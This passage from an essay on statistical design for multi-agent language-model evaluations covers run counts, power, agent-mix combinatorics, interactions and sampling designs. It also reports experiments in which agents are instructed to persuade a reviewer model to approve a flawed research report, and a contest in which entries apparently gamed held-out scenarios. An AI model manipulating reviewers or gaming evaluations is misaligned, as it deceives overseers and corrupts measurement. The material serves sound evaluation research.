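| All pairs, one scenario | 3,600 | 6–7 points | 1,440 | 9–10 points |
| All pairs, three environments | 21,600 | 2 points | 8,640 | 3 points |

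A study with more than 50,000 runs can still miss a 20-point effect on a particular pair of models. One reason is the large number of tests. With 216 combinations of pair, treatment and environment, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 11 false alarms if no treatment had any effect. Smith and colleagues therefore divided 0.05 by 216, which is called the *Bonferroni correction*. For a pair in one scenario, this raises the minimum detectable effect given by the formula for two rates from about 12 points to about 22, close to the simulated 24 to 25. The correction reduces statistical power as much as discarding about 60% of the runs would.

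The 2-point figure in the last row applies only to an average over all pairs and six scenarios. In one environment, a treatment had an average effect of 14 points in the runs that Smith and colleagues kept, but the estimates for individual pairs ranged from −6 to +67. Even a very precise average can be a poor prediction for a particular pair. How well the average extends to other models and scenarios depends on how many configurations the evaluator tests.

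This kind of analysis is only as reliable as the pilot. Smith and colleagues' pilot included only two of the three treatments, so they reused one treatment's estimates for the third. Increasing the variation by half was a sensible precaution, but the size of the increase was a guess. The analysis was useful mainly because it showed in advance which questions the study could answer. Even a 40-point effect on a single pair in one scenario could go undetected after the exclusions, so they planned to rely on pooled results for that part of the study.

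### How many runs recent studies use

Recent multi-agent studies use between one and several hundred runs per configuration. The table shows what typical run counts can detect with 80% power at a 5% significance level, using a t test for means and Fisher's test for rates. The last column gives the one-sided 95% bound.

| Runs per arm | Example | Smallest detectable difference in means | Lowest rate distinguishable from 20% | Highest rate compatible with no events |
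|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Language-model versions of classic simulations, Zhang and colleagues | 3.1σ | None | 63% |
| 5 | Chicago housing simulation, Zhang and colleagues | 2.0σ | None | 45% |
| 10 | Job market, Chiu and colleagues | 1.3σ | 88% | 26% |
| 30 | Online forum, *Towards Operational Validation* | 0.74σ | 58% | 10% |
| 120 | Anthropic's conflict experiment | 0.36σ | 37% | 2.5% |
| 400 | Anthropic's group decisions with divided information | 0.20σ | 29% | 0.7% |

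The middle columns apply when both arms have the same number of runs, but researchers sometimes run the cheaper arm more often. For the classic simulations, Zhang and colleagues ran the rule-based versions ten times and each language model three times. If both arms have the same σ, the seven extra rule-based runs reduce the standard error of the difference from 0.82σ to 0.66σ. Adding more cannot reduce it below 0.58σ while the language model has only three runs.

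*Towards Operational Validation* cites reviews which found that nearly all simulation studies of this kind report a single run. Zhang and colleagues ran each of their three economic forecasting simulations once, and explain that repeating them would exceed a typical research budget. They compare the forecasts with official statistics over several years, which tests the accuracy of each run but does not show how much accuracy would vary if they repeated it.

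The reported number of runs can also count the wrong thing, such as test episodes instead of training runs. In another of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, agents learn to negotiate drug purchases. The researchers trained the agents once for each purchasing task, always with the same seed, and then tested them over 1,000 episodes. Those episodes precisely measure how one set of trained agents behaves, but a second round of training might produce agents that behave differently.

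"Five seeds" can likewise mean far more than five runs. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used five seeds for most of its experiments, but each seed covered 12 group problems, 20 games or 30 graph-colouring tasks, giving 60, 100 or 150 runs per condition. Readers need to know what each seed covered to judge what a study can establish.

### Whether large effects need few runs

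Few runs can be enough when researchers are looking for large effects, since an effect ten times as large takes a hundredth of the runs. Bjarnason and colleagues say that a single run per agent might be enough to detect a 10-point improvement. With a standard deviation (σ) of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a 10-point gap is very unlikely to be luck. This calculation requires σ, which they already knew from earlier repeated runs and which a single run of each agent can't provide.

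Liu and colleagues' main result is a good test of this defence. Groups of 24 agents, each with different information, had to find the right answer to a problem, while one central agent always insisted on a wrong one. When a program showed the agents little more than the central agent's messages, accuracy was 0.09 ± 0.08. When it showed them messages from most of the group, accuracy rose to 0.73 ± 0.07. If the ± figures are standard deviations between seeds, the gap is eight times the larger one, so five seeds are plenty.

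But each of those seeds averages 12 problems, whereas a single discussion gives only a yes or a no. With five discussions per condition, even a true difference as large as 9% against 73% would be significant in only about 43% of studies. Reaching 80% power would take 11 discussions per condition.

Some effects in the same paper are less clear. In a simpler estimation task with eight seeds, Liu and colleagues tested a correction that keeps one agent from dominating what the others read. For one model, it reduced the average error from 41.5 ± 4.7 to 15.5 ± 23.6. Errors can't be negative, so a standard deviation this much larger than the mean suggests that the correction worked well for most seeds and badly for a few. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 6 to 46. The correction probably helps, but eight seeds are too few to tell whether it helps a little or a lot. If the spread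 stayed the same, detecting a further halving of the error would take about 145 seeds per arm.

The more serious weakness of the defence is that evaluators rarely know in advance that an effect is large. They often infer it from the small study itself, where only large observed differences can be significant. An earlier study, a pilot with a different set of runs, or a clear reason to expect near-certain outcomes would be better grounds for using few runs. A small study that finds no significant effect also can't support the claim that no important effect exists.

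I find the defence convincing for claims that a difference exists, when that difference is several times the known run-to-run variation. It does not cover claims about how large the difference is, which of two similar models is better, or whether a rare failure can occur. In Anthropic's experiment on group decisions, about 19 runs per model would usually have been enough to detect the gap between Mythos 5 (85% correct) and the best of the other models (36%). With 400 runs, the margin of error around the 85% is about 3.5 points.

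## How agent mixes, roles and settings multiply

The run counts in the previous section are per configuration, so the size of a full study also depends on the number of configurations. In the invented job queue, six candidate models can fill five positions, and the number of ways to fill them depends on whether the positions differ.

### Counting the configurations

If each position has its own role, any of the k models can fill each of the n positions, which gives

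kⁿ = 6⁵ = 7,776 assignments.

If the positions are interchangeable, only the number of copies of each model matters. Write the agents as circles and separate the models with slashes, so that oo/o//oo// stands for two copies of A, one of B, none of C, two of D, and none of E or F. Every mix is one arrangement of n circles and k − 1 slashes, and choosing which n of the n + k − 1 places hold circles determines it. The number of mixes is therefore

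C(n + k − 1, n) = C(10, 5) = 252,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Many tests lie between these two cases. If one agent coordinates four interchangeable workers, there are 6 choices of coordinator and C(9, 4) = 126 mixes of workers, or 756 combinations.

Four prompts, three networks that determine who can message whom, and a choice between public and private messages give 24 combinations of settings. Pairing each of the 252 mixes with each combination gives 6,048 configurations, and 30 runs of each make 181,440 runs. A seventh model would add 210 mixes and 151,200 runs.

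| Positions | Assignments of six models | Mixes of six models | Runs for all mixes, with 24 settings and 30 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 21 | 15,120 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 252 | 181,440 |
| 10 | 60,466,176 | 3,003 | 2,162,160 |
| 20 | about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 53,130 | 38,253,600 |

Of the 252 mixes, 6 contain a single model, 60 contain two and 186 contain three or more. Studies that run only copies of one model therefore cover at most 6 of the 252. Anthropic's conflict experiment, with six models and three agents per run, tested 6 of 56 possible mixes.

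An average over "all mixes" also needs stated weights. If five users each pick one of the six models at random, one of the 7,776 possible assignments gives five copies of A, while 120 give one copy each of A to E. Single-model groups make up 2.4% of the mixes but would arise less than 0.1% of the time under random selection.

### When positions are interchangeable

The same counting method also shrinks payoff tables. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of a model in games where all players choose an action at once without communicating. In the team games, the payoffs depend only on how many members of each team choose each action. A team of three agents with three actions each has 3³ = 27 possible sets of choices but only C(5, 3) = 10 possible counts. The payoff table for two such teams therefore needs 10 × 10 = 100 cells instead of 27 × 27 = 729, without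 losing information.

This works only if swapping two agents makes no difference. In the job queue, swapping them would matter if the program always read the first agent's requests first. Randomizing the reading order in every run makes the positions interchangeable again, at least for averages over many runs.

Conversations are harder to treat this way because one agent has to speak first. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, had pairs of models solve a maze on a 6 × 6 grid. Each agent's map hid about half the cells, but the two maps together showed the whole maze, and the agents had to agree on every move. The score was the share of the distance to the goal that the pair covered. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. The pair tended to keep using the first speaker's way of describing the maze,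 and o3 partly imitated GPT-4.1 mini's vaguer style when it spoke second.

The study's 32 models form 1,024 ordered pairs, compared with 528 if order is ignored. Running each ordered pair 50 times, the minimum Davidson and colleagues used, would take 51,200 runs. They tested selected pairs instead.

### What additivity would save

A full study would be unnecessary if effects simply added up. Suppose each copy of a model contributed a fixed amount to the number of finished jobs, and each prompt, network and message setting contributed another fixed amount. The average of any configuration would be

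Y = μ + Σ nᵢaᵢ + prompt effect + network effect + message effect,

where nᵢ is the number of copies of model i and aᵢ is its contribution. Only 12 numbers in this equation are free: one overall level, five differences between models, three between prompts, two between networks and one between message settings. Twelve well-chosen configurations, measured precisely enough, would predict the other 6,036.

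Suppose five copies of model A finish 350 jobs and five copies of model B finish 250. If the effects are additive, replacing one A with a B lowers the total by 20 jobs, so a group with two copies of B should finish 310. But if two copies of B are enough to overload the queue, the actual average might be 200. Statisticians call this departure from additivity an *interaction*. The term describes the averages, not contact between agents, since agents that exchange many messages can still have additive effects.

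### Models that succeed alone and fail in pairs

To separate skill at mazes from skill at working together, Davidson and colleagues first tested each model alone with both partial maps, then paired it with a copy of itself. Nearly every model did much worse in the pair, and the drop was especially large for small distilled models, which developers had trained to imitate larger ones.

Solo scores did not predict which models would work well in pairs. Both o3 and GPT-4.1 mini could solve the mazes alone, but only o3 did well when paired with a copy of itself. In its opening message, o3 defined a coordinate system, stated where the path started and asked for the missing cells. GPT-4.1 mini explained the map symbols but did not define a way to describe positions.

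Results for same-model pairs did not predict how mixed pairs would do either. If the two agents' contributions were additive, a mixed pair's score, averaged over both speaking orders, would equal the average of the two same-model pairs' scores. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini did worse together than either did with a copy of itself. Flash-Lite also gained nothing from working with the stronger GPT-4.1, although it did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models date from 2025 and the task was artificial, so the size of the drop may not apply to current models. Still, the comparison shows that a partner's strength is not enough to predict how much it helps.

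### Why individual behaviour does not determine the group outcome

Measuring each agent's behaviour within the group in more detail does not always avoid this problem. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which even knowing exactly how often each agent takes each action is not enough.

Two agents each choose 0 or 1 in each of two rounds and succeed if their second-round choices match. In the first round, both choose at random with equal probability. In the second, agent 1 repeats its choice. Agent 2 also repeats its own choice if it has not seen agent 1's. If it has, one type of agent 2 copies agent 1's choice and another type chooses the opposite.

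| | Each agent's chance of choosing 1, in either round | Success, choice hidden | Success, choice shown | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 copies | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |
| Agent 2 does the opposite | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |

Every agent chooses action 1 half of the time in every round and condition, whichever type agent 2 is. A table of individual action rates would therefore be identical for the two types, even though showing agent 2 the choice guarantees success with one type and failure with the other. The table would omit how agent 2's choice depends on what it has seen.

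An evaluator can measure such responses in a single agent by giving it invented histories. Two histories are enough in this example, but the number needed grows quickly in longer interactions, as the group-size experiments below illustrate.

### How outcomes change with group size

Evaluators often fix group size at one convenient value. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied it from 2 agents to many thousands in a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and a run normally ends when the group agrees on one word. The researchers chose word pairs with social meaning because models are often biased toward one of the two words.

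For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose with size:

| Agents | Groups that agreed on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

The curve flattens as agents are added, so reaching 100% takes far more agents than the estimate of about 26 from a straight line through the first two results. The number of agents at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to around 10,000, depending on the model and the word pair.

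For some pairs, the preferred word also changed. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". An evaluator who tested only groups of up to five would have missed this reversal. Bigger groups do not always agree more easily, since large Llama groups often failed to agree on two of the eleven word pairs.

Results from a small group of agents can therefore be a poor guide to how a large group behaves. However, large groups can need fewer runs because their outcomes can vary less. In the GPT-4o example, the variance of the yes/no outcome falls from 0.24 with three agents to 0.019 with 100.

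Group size can also change the effect of other settings. In Sinishaw and colleagues' two-player games, raising the number of actions from two to ten hardly changed the models' scores. In the team games, with four to six players, moving from two actions to three lowered nearly all scores. Gemma 4 e4B was mediocre in the two-player games but one of the two best models in the team games, where its scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.49 with two actions and from −0.12 to 0.24 with three. On this scale, 1 is the best possible joint result and 0 is the worst symmetric *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The comparison is only suggestive, because the team games had different payoff rules and the researchers ran each just eight or nine times. They also left the two strongest models out of the team games to save money, so it is unknown whether those models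 would have repeated their two-player success.

Studies of teamwork on ordinary problems support the same conclusion. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their potential, even when told which member was the expert, because they compromised instead of following that member. The problem grew with team size. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that gains from adding agents are neither linear nor guaranteed, and depend strongly on the mix of agents and how they coordinate.

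### Scheduling negotiations, pair by pair

An average over all pairs can hide large effects in opposite directions. In one of Smith and colleagues' environments, two assistants negotiate a one-hour meeting for their employers. Each employer's preferred slot is inconvenient for the other, and exactly one slot is acceptable to both. The first assistant scores 1 for its employer's preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an inconvenient one or no meeting. Without special instructions, 97% of runs ended on an acceptable slot.

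The experimenters then told the first assistant to hold out for its preferred slot and use persuasion. In the runs where it did so without breaking the rules, its average score over all 18 pairs of models rose by only 0.02 (95% interval −0.01 to +0.05), but the effects for individual pairs ranged from −0.50 to +0.39.

The next table includes all runs, whether or not the first assistant followed its instructions, so the comparison stays fully randomised. Each effect is estimated from 100 runs with the persuasion prompt and 100 without.

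| First assistant | Against Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Against Gemma 4 31B | Against GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.21 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.47 | +0.20 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.41 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.50 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −0.26 | +0.17 | +0.09 |

The average of all 18 effects is −0.003. Gemma and GPT-5.4 Mini gave in to the first assistant in 47% and 62% of the persuasion runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. Sonnet offered the compromise slot in 94% of runs, but the first assistant often refused it, and 62% of these negotiations ended without a meeting. With Grok 4.20 as the first assistant, every negotiation against Sonnet went from a compromise to no deal.

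These results are a strong argument against reporting only the pooled effect, but weaker evidence against additivity. Most of the spread in the table comes from one column. Differences between the three target models account for 75% of the variance, and differences between first assistants account for 7%. The remaining 17% is specific to particular pairs, and sampling noise explains only about one percentage point of it. An additive model with 8 parameters would therefore describe the 18 effects fairly well. Its largest error is for Sonnet against itself, where it predicts a loss of 0.23 but the actual effect was zero.

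The same calculation gives a different result in another of Smith and colleagues' environments, where one agent tries to persuade a reviewer to approve a flawed research report. In this environment, 54% of the variance is specific to pairs, and noise accounts for only about 4 points of that. Persuasion by Gemini 3.1 Pro raised approval by 26 percentage points when Sonnet was the reviewer and had no detectable effect on Gemma. Persuasion by GPT-5.4 raised approval by 5 points with Sonnet and 35 points with Gemma. An evaluator who assumed that effects were nearly additive here, as they were in the scheduling task, would have misjudged which model was the greater threat to at least one of the reviewers.

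### Where simple models predict well

Additivity can be exact when agents work separately and a program combines their answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies the psychologist Ivan Steiner's classification of group tasks to teams of up to 30 agents. In a *compensatory* task, the group's answer is the average of its members' estimates. The expected group answer is then the average of the members' expected answers, so knowing each model's expected answer is enough to predict the expected answer of any mix.

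In a *disjunctive* task, the group succeeds if any member does. If the members' successes are independent, the group's chance of success is

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is member i's chance of success alone. Two agents that succeed 60% of the time and three that succeed 30% of the time would together reach 1 − 0.4² × 0.7³, or 95%. This is additive too, once the evaluator takes the logarithm of the chance of failure.

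Adding agents helps less when they tend to solve the same tasks. With five independent agents that each have a 30% success rate, at least one would solve 83% of tasks, but five copies that always solve the same 30% of tasks would stay at 30%. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) therefore selects teams using each model's own quality and a measure of how differently each pair of models answers. For six models, that takes 6 individual scores and 15 pair measures. This method assumes that nothing important depends on three models at once, which is more plausible when a program combines the answers than when the agents talk to each other.

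Tests of teamwork itself also support simple models. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) models the log-odds of passing a test, ln(p / (1 − p)), as the sum of the AI model's ability, an adjustment for the type of teamwork, and the task's difficulty. The same increase in log-odds raises a success rate from 50% to 73% or from 90% to 96%, so effects can add up on this scale even though the changes in percentage points differ. For test runs left out of the fitting, the additive model gave the actual result a probability of about 71% on average (a geometric mean), compared with 65% for a prediction from the AI model's own average on that type of teamwork.

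That is a real improvement, but the additive terms describe a model and a task, so they do not show that the contributions of two teammates add up. A task's difficulty for models working alone was also a poor guide to its difficulty for a team. Tasks that more models failed alone tended to be harder as team tests, but the rank correlation was only 0.18 in magnitude. It reached 0.53 for tasks that involved taking over work.

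Group size may also follow simple rules. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a two-parameter law for how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. Fitting it to a small pilot would replace testing every combination of team size, number of peers and rounds of revision. Extra agents keep adding evidence if one parameter, β, is positive, but soon stop helping if it is near zero. The law describes how diverse the answers are and how much the errors overlap, so it would not have predicted the reversal in the Llama groups.

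Flint and colleagues' own method is the best argument for predicting group behavior from single agents. For their large simulations, they recorded the probability that a model would choose each word given every possible memory, then had simulated agents choose words with those probabilities instead of calling the model at each step. The results closely matched those of direct runs with the models. With two words and a memory of up to five encounters, each encounter has four possible outcomes, so there are 1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365 possible memories.

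The single-agent data that worked here was a complete record of how the model responds to others. A short solo test would measure only the model's initial preference, which was not enough. When the choice was between "her" and "his", the four models started with nearly the same preference, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents tended toward "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents toward "his". However, a complete record soon becomes impractical. With three words instead of two, there would be 66,430 possible memories, and agents that write free text have far too many possible histories to list.

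## Choosing which configurations to run

The job queue has 6,048 configurations, and few evaluators could run more than a small share of them. Every way of choosing a subset relies on an assumption about the configurations it leaves out. Whether that assumption is safe depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate.

### Weighting the agent mixes

The *target quantity* is the exact number an evaluation sets out to estimate, including the scenarios and co-players over which it averages. "How well model A works with others" is too vague, because it doesn't specify which others, or how often each of them turns up. If θ_c is the true average result in configuration c, most target quantities have the form

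Q = Σ w_c θ_c,

where the weights w_c add up to 1.

Suppose the operator of the queue has to choose model A or B for one position, and customers bring the other four agents. Model C waits for replies, while model D often resends its requests. The table gives invented averages for total jobs finished.

| Other four agents | Expected share of use | Jobs with A | Jobs with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of C | 80% | 440 | 400 |
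| Two of C, two of D | 10% | 250 | 380 |
| Four copies of D | 10% | 210 | 150 |
| **Weighted by expected deployment** | | **398** | **373** |
| **Equal weights** | | **300** | **310** |
| **Worst case** | | **210** | **150** |

Model A does better under the expected deployment mix and in the worst case, but model B has the higher equal-weighted average. Deployment weights suit an operator who knows the customers, but they are forecasts, and the two models would be about level if the share of half-patient groups rose from 10% to 25% at the expense of the all-C groups. The equal-weighted average depends on which mixes the evaluator happened to list, so it is less neutral than it looks.

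Reporting the worst case makes sense when a single bad outcome is unacceptable, but the worst case is hard to estimate because the lowest observed average often partly reflects bad luck. Suppose all mixes had the same true average, with ten runs of each and a standard deviation of 116 jobs between runs. The lowest of three observed averages would be about 31 jobs too low, and the lowest of 252 would be about 100 too low. Running the apparent worst mix again and estimating its average from only the new runs removes this bias, although a different mix may be the true worst.

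The weights given to different mixes of teammates can even determine whether a strategy looks perfect. *PACT* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent works with two teammates drawn from three groups. Action 1 is right unless one teammate is from group 1 and the other is from group 3. An agent that always chooses action 1 succeeds every time if both teammates always come from the same group, two times in three if they always come from different groups, and seven times in nine if each teammate's group is an independent random draw. An evaluator who publishes the average for each mix lets readers apply their own weights.

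### Testing one model among fixed co-players

Testing each model as the *focal agent* among a fixed *background population* of other agents reduces the number of mixes. With four such populations, six models need 24 mixes instead of 252, and a seventh model adds 4 instead of 210. The comparison is fair in that every model meets the same co-players, but the result applies only to co-players like these.

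Melting Pot, a test suite for social behaviour in artificial agents, uses this design. Each of its more than 250 test scenarios combines a physical environment with a background population (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, *Beyond the high score*, 2025). The score is the focal agents' average return, scaled so that 0 matches the worst baseline agents and 1 matches the best.

Twenty-three teams took part in a Melting Pot contest. In the final phase, each team could submit up to three entries, which the organisers tested on 51 held-back scenarios. Most entries played 80 episodes, but eight weaker ones played 20. If results varied equally for all entries, the averages for those eight had standard errors twice as large as the others.

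The organisers reported that the winner used hard-coded rules written for particular environments. Tešić and colleagues also found that the top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that did not require cooperation, and suggested that at least one team may have targeted those scenarios. Holding scenarios back did not prevent this, because a held-out scenario can put new co-players into a familiar environment. The average over the 51 scenarios was therefore an imperfect measure of cooperation, however many episodes each entry played.

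A fixed background also can't show what happens when the focal model becomes common. In the earlier queue example, the patient prompt looked harmful when two agents used it but helped when all five did. Melting Pot partly addresses this by testing focal agents both in the minority, as visitors, and in the majority, as residents.

### Changing one thing or several at once

The evaluator can also start from one baseline configuration and change one thing at a time. If the baseline is five copies of model A, the evaluator can replace one copy with each of the other five models in turn, then try the three other prompts, the two other networks and the other message setting. With the baseline, this gives 12 configurations, exactly the number needed to estimate the 12 parameters of the additive model in the previous section. The design never tests two changes together, so it would miss an overload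 that requires two copies of B.

Changing one factor at a time uses runs inefficiently. Suppose there are three factors with two options each, and the evaluator can run four configurations n times each. Changing one factor at a time compares n runs with n others to estimate each effect, so each estimate has a variance of 2σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single run's result. A *fractional factorial design* changes several factors at once in a balanced way, so it compares 2n runs with 2n others for each effect. This halves the variance with the same number of runs.

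The next table applies this design to the job queue. It shows four of the eight combinations of mix, prompt and message setting, with invented averages.

| Mix | Prompt | Messages | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of A | Old | Public | 350 |
| Three of A, two of B | Old | Private | 210 |
| Five of A | New | Private | 410 |
| Three of A, two of B | New | Public | 390 |

Each option appears in two of the four configurations. The two with the new prompt average 400 jobs and the two with the old prompt average 280, so the estimated effect of the new prompt is +120 jobs. The same calculation gives estimated effects of −80 jobs for two copies of B and +60 jobs for public messages.

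Suppose public messages make no difference. The 60 jobs then come entirely from an interaction between mix and prompt. The two copies of B reduce the number of jobs by 140 with the old prompt but by only 20 with the new one. In these four configurations, messages are public exactly when the mix and the prompt are both at their baseline or have both changed, so the design can't separate the effect of messages from this interaction. Statisticians call such effects *aliased*. The other four configurations would give −60 for public messages, and averaging the two halves would give the correct answer of zero.

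Larger designs can separate more effects. With five two-option factors, running a well-chosen 16 of the 32 possible configurations is enough to estimate every main effect and every two-factor interaction, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Designs that also require two-factor interactions to be negligible would be risky in settings like Smith and colleagues' report reviews, where those interactions were large.

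### Covering every pair of settings

An evaluator looking for failures may care more about trying many combinations than about estimating averages. A *covering array* is a set of configurations in which every pair of settings occurs at least once.

Suppose the five queue positions have different roles, and any of the six models can fill each role. With the four prompts, three networks and two message settings, there are eight factors and 186,624 configurations, but only 656 pairs of settings. Any two roles have 36 combinations of models, so a covering array needs at least 36 configurations. A simple construction needs 49:

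1. Label each configuration with two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 6.
2. Give seven of the factors the values a, a + b, a + 2b and so on up to a + 6b, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. Give the eighth factor the value b.
3. Translate the values into models, prompts and other settings. Where a factor has fewer than seven options, replace the unused values with any of its options.

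For any two factors, each of the 49 pairs of values from step 2 occurs exactly once, so every pair of actual settings occurs at least once.

This design works best when a bad pair causes a failure in every run. If a pair makes the queue collapse in only 20% of runs, a single run of the configuration containing it will miss the problem 80% of the time. Finding it with 95% probability takes 14 runs of each of the 49 configurations, or 686 in total. The design can also miss failures that need three particular settings, because any three roles have 216 combinations of models and 49 configurations can include at most 23% of them.

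A covering array is also a poor way to estimate a target quantity. Most pairs of models occur in only one configuration, where the other six settings also affect the result, and the array does not reflect how often each configuration would occur in use.

### Drawing configurations at random

If the evaluator draws configurations at random, with probabilities equal to their weights in the target quantity, the plain average of the results is an unbiased estimate of that quantity, however strongly the settings interact. With a standard deviation of 60 jobs between configurations and 116 between runs, one run of each of 60 random configurations gives a standard error of about 17 jobs.

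A mixed model can then estimate the effects of individual settings from the same data. It describes run r of configuration c as

Y_cr = μ + (effects of the models, prompt, network and messages) + b_c + e_cr,

where b_c is the configuration's own deviation from the additive prediction and e_cr is run-to-run noise. The variance of b_c measures how badly additivity fails. The evaluator has to run at least some configurations more than once, because a single run can't separate b_c from e_cr. As in the earlier analysis of correlated agents, a small number of configurations gives a poor estimate of this variance.

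Random sampling usually misses rare combinations. If exactly one of the 252 mixes is dangerous and all are equally likely, 60 random draws have only a 21% chance of including it. An evaluator who suspects that a particular mix is dangerous should test it separately and give the result its proper weight in the average.

### Simplifying the game

Researchers in *empirical game-theoretic analysis* use simulations to estimate how much each player gains from each combination of strategies, then look for Nash equilibria. For an AI evaluation, a strategy can be a choice of model. Because many players and strategies produce too many combinations, these researchers often use *player reduction*, which approximates a game with n players by one with fewer. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the field, describes three versions:

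- In hierarchical reduction, which Wellman and colleagues introduced in 2005, each of p reduced players controls n/p of the original players. A change of strategy therefore moves a whole block of players at once.
- In twins reduction, there are two reduced players. Each controls one original player and treats the other as representing everyone else, so the effect of a single player switching remains visible.
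- Deviation-preserving reduction extends this idea to more than two reduced players.

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) used the last of these for a simulated financial market, reducing 25 traders to five. From the point of view of one trader, each of the other four reduced players stands for six real ones. With ten trading strategies, this requires

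10 × C(13, 4) = 7,150

combinations for the traders, compared with C(34, 9), or about 52 million, without the reduction. The simulation still contains all 25 traders, so the group keeps its real size and only the choice of mixes is coarser.

The saving is smaller in the five-agent queue. Twins reduction tests one copy of any model with four copies of any model, including the same one, which is 36 of the 252 mixes. With three reduced players, one stands for a single agent and the other two stand for two agents each, which raises the number to 126. The 36 mixes show whether a single user would gain by switching away from a model that everyone else uses. They do not include three copies of A with two of B, so the evaluator has to guess from the mixes with one and four copies of B how many copies of B there are when the overload begins.

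According to the survey, deviation-preserving reduction has been reasonably accurate for a range of natural games, but such approximations can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case. *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* (2023) likewise says researchers use player reduction "in the hope" that the results approximately hold for the large game. That hope is least justified at a threshold, such as the point where the queue overloads. Running a few of the omitted mixes would test the approximation.

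### How many configurations a general rule needs

When an evaluation tries to establish a rule that holds across models and tasks, the number of configurations matters as much as the number of runs of each. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested a rule from earlier work by Kim and colleagues. According to that rule, a team of agents outperforms a single agent when the single agent succeeds in less than about 45% of tasks, and does worse when the single agent succeeds more often.

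Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team of three agents built from the same model. The agents served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Testing six models in these three domains gave 18 cells, and in each cell the single agent and the team each handled 50 tasks three times. Yang and Shi wanted to estimate the slope of the team's gain against the single agent's ability. A slope of −0.20 means that the gain falls by 2 percentage points for every 10 points of ability.

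Regressing the gain on the single agent's score in the same cell produces a negative slope too often. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's score, so chance error in the single agent's score affects both sides of the regression. If both systems truly succeed 60% of the time and the team scores 60%, a single agent that scores 65% by chance gives a gain of −5 points, and one that scores 55% gives +5. A line through these two results has a slope of −1, even though ability has no effect on the gain.

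If λ is the share of variance in the observed scores that reflects true ability, and the two systems' sampling errors are independent, the estimated slope approaches

λβ − (1 − λ),

where β is the true slope. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0, it is −0.1. Yang and Shi avoided this by measuring each model's ability on the other two domains. Noise in that measure shrinks the slope toward zero, but it can't create one.

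Before analysing the results, they simulated 400 studies for each of several designs. The table shows the percentage that found a negative slope.

| Measure of ability | Cells | Runs per task | No true slope | Slope −0.10 | Slope −0.20 | Slope −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cell (naive) | 18 | 3 | 20% | 67% | 99% | 100% |
| Same cell (naive) | 27 | 3 | 19% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Other domains | 18 | 3 | 7% | 37% | 74% | 94% |
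| Other domains | 27 | 3 | 7% | 40% | 77% | 95% |
| Other domains | 27 | 5 | 10% | 51% | 93% | 99% |

The naive test gives a false alarm in about one in five studies, so its high power is misleading. Adding cells doesn't solve the problem. Even the better test gives false alarms more often than the 2.5% expected on the negative side of a 95% interval.

In the simulation, increasing the number of cells from 18 to 27 made almost no difference to the better test, while increasing the number of runs per task helped a lot. But the simulation included only noise from the tasks and assumed that every cell otherwise lay exactly on the line, so it may overstate the advantage of more runs over more configurations.

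The planning calculation was far too optimistic because it left out the differences between configurations. In the 12 cells that Yang and Shi could use for the main test, the variance around the fitted line was 18.6 times what task sampling alone would produce. The estimated slope was −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.51 to +0.68, so they could not tell whether the team's gain depended on ability. Task sampling accounted for only about 5% of the variance around the line, so even unlimited runs of the same cells would have narrowed the interval by only about 3%. With the same scatter and range of abilities, detecting a slope of −0.20 with 80% power would take around 500 cells.

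Yang and Shi also simulated the original validation, in which the 45% rule had predicted the direction of the gain in 15 of 16 cells. Each cell had 20 tasks with one run per task. If the true slope were −0.30, the rule would get 74% of the directions right on average in such a study, compared with 60% if there were no slope. It would get 15 of 16 right in 4% of simulated studies with the slope and 1% without it. The original result is therefore only modest evidence for the rule. It would be unusual in either case, which suggests either luck or effects that the simulation did not capture. The original validation also took the best of four team designs in each cell, which makes gains for teams more likely.

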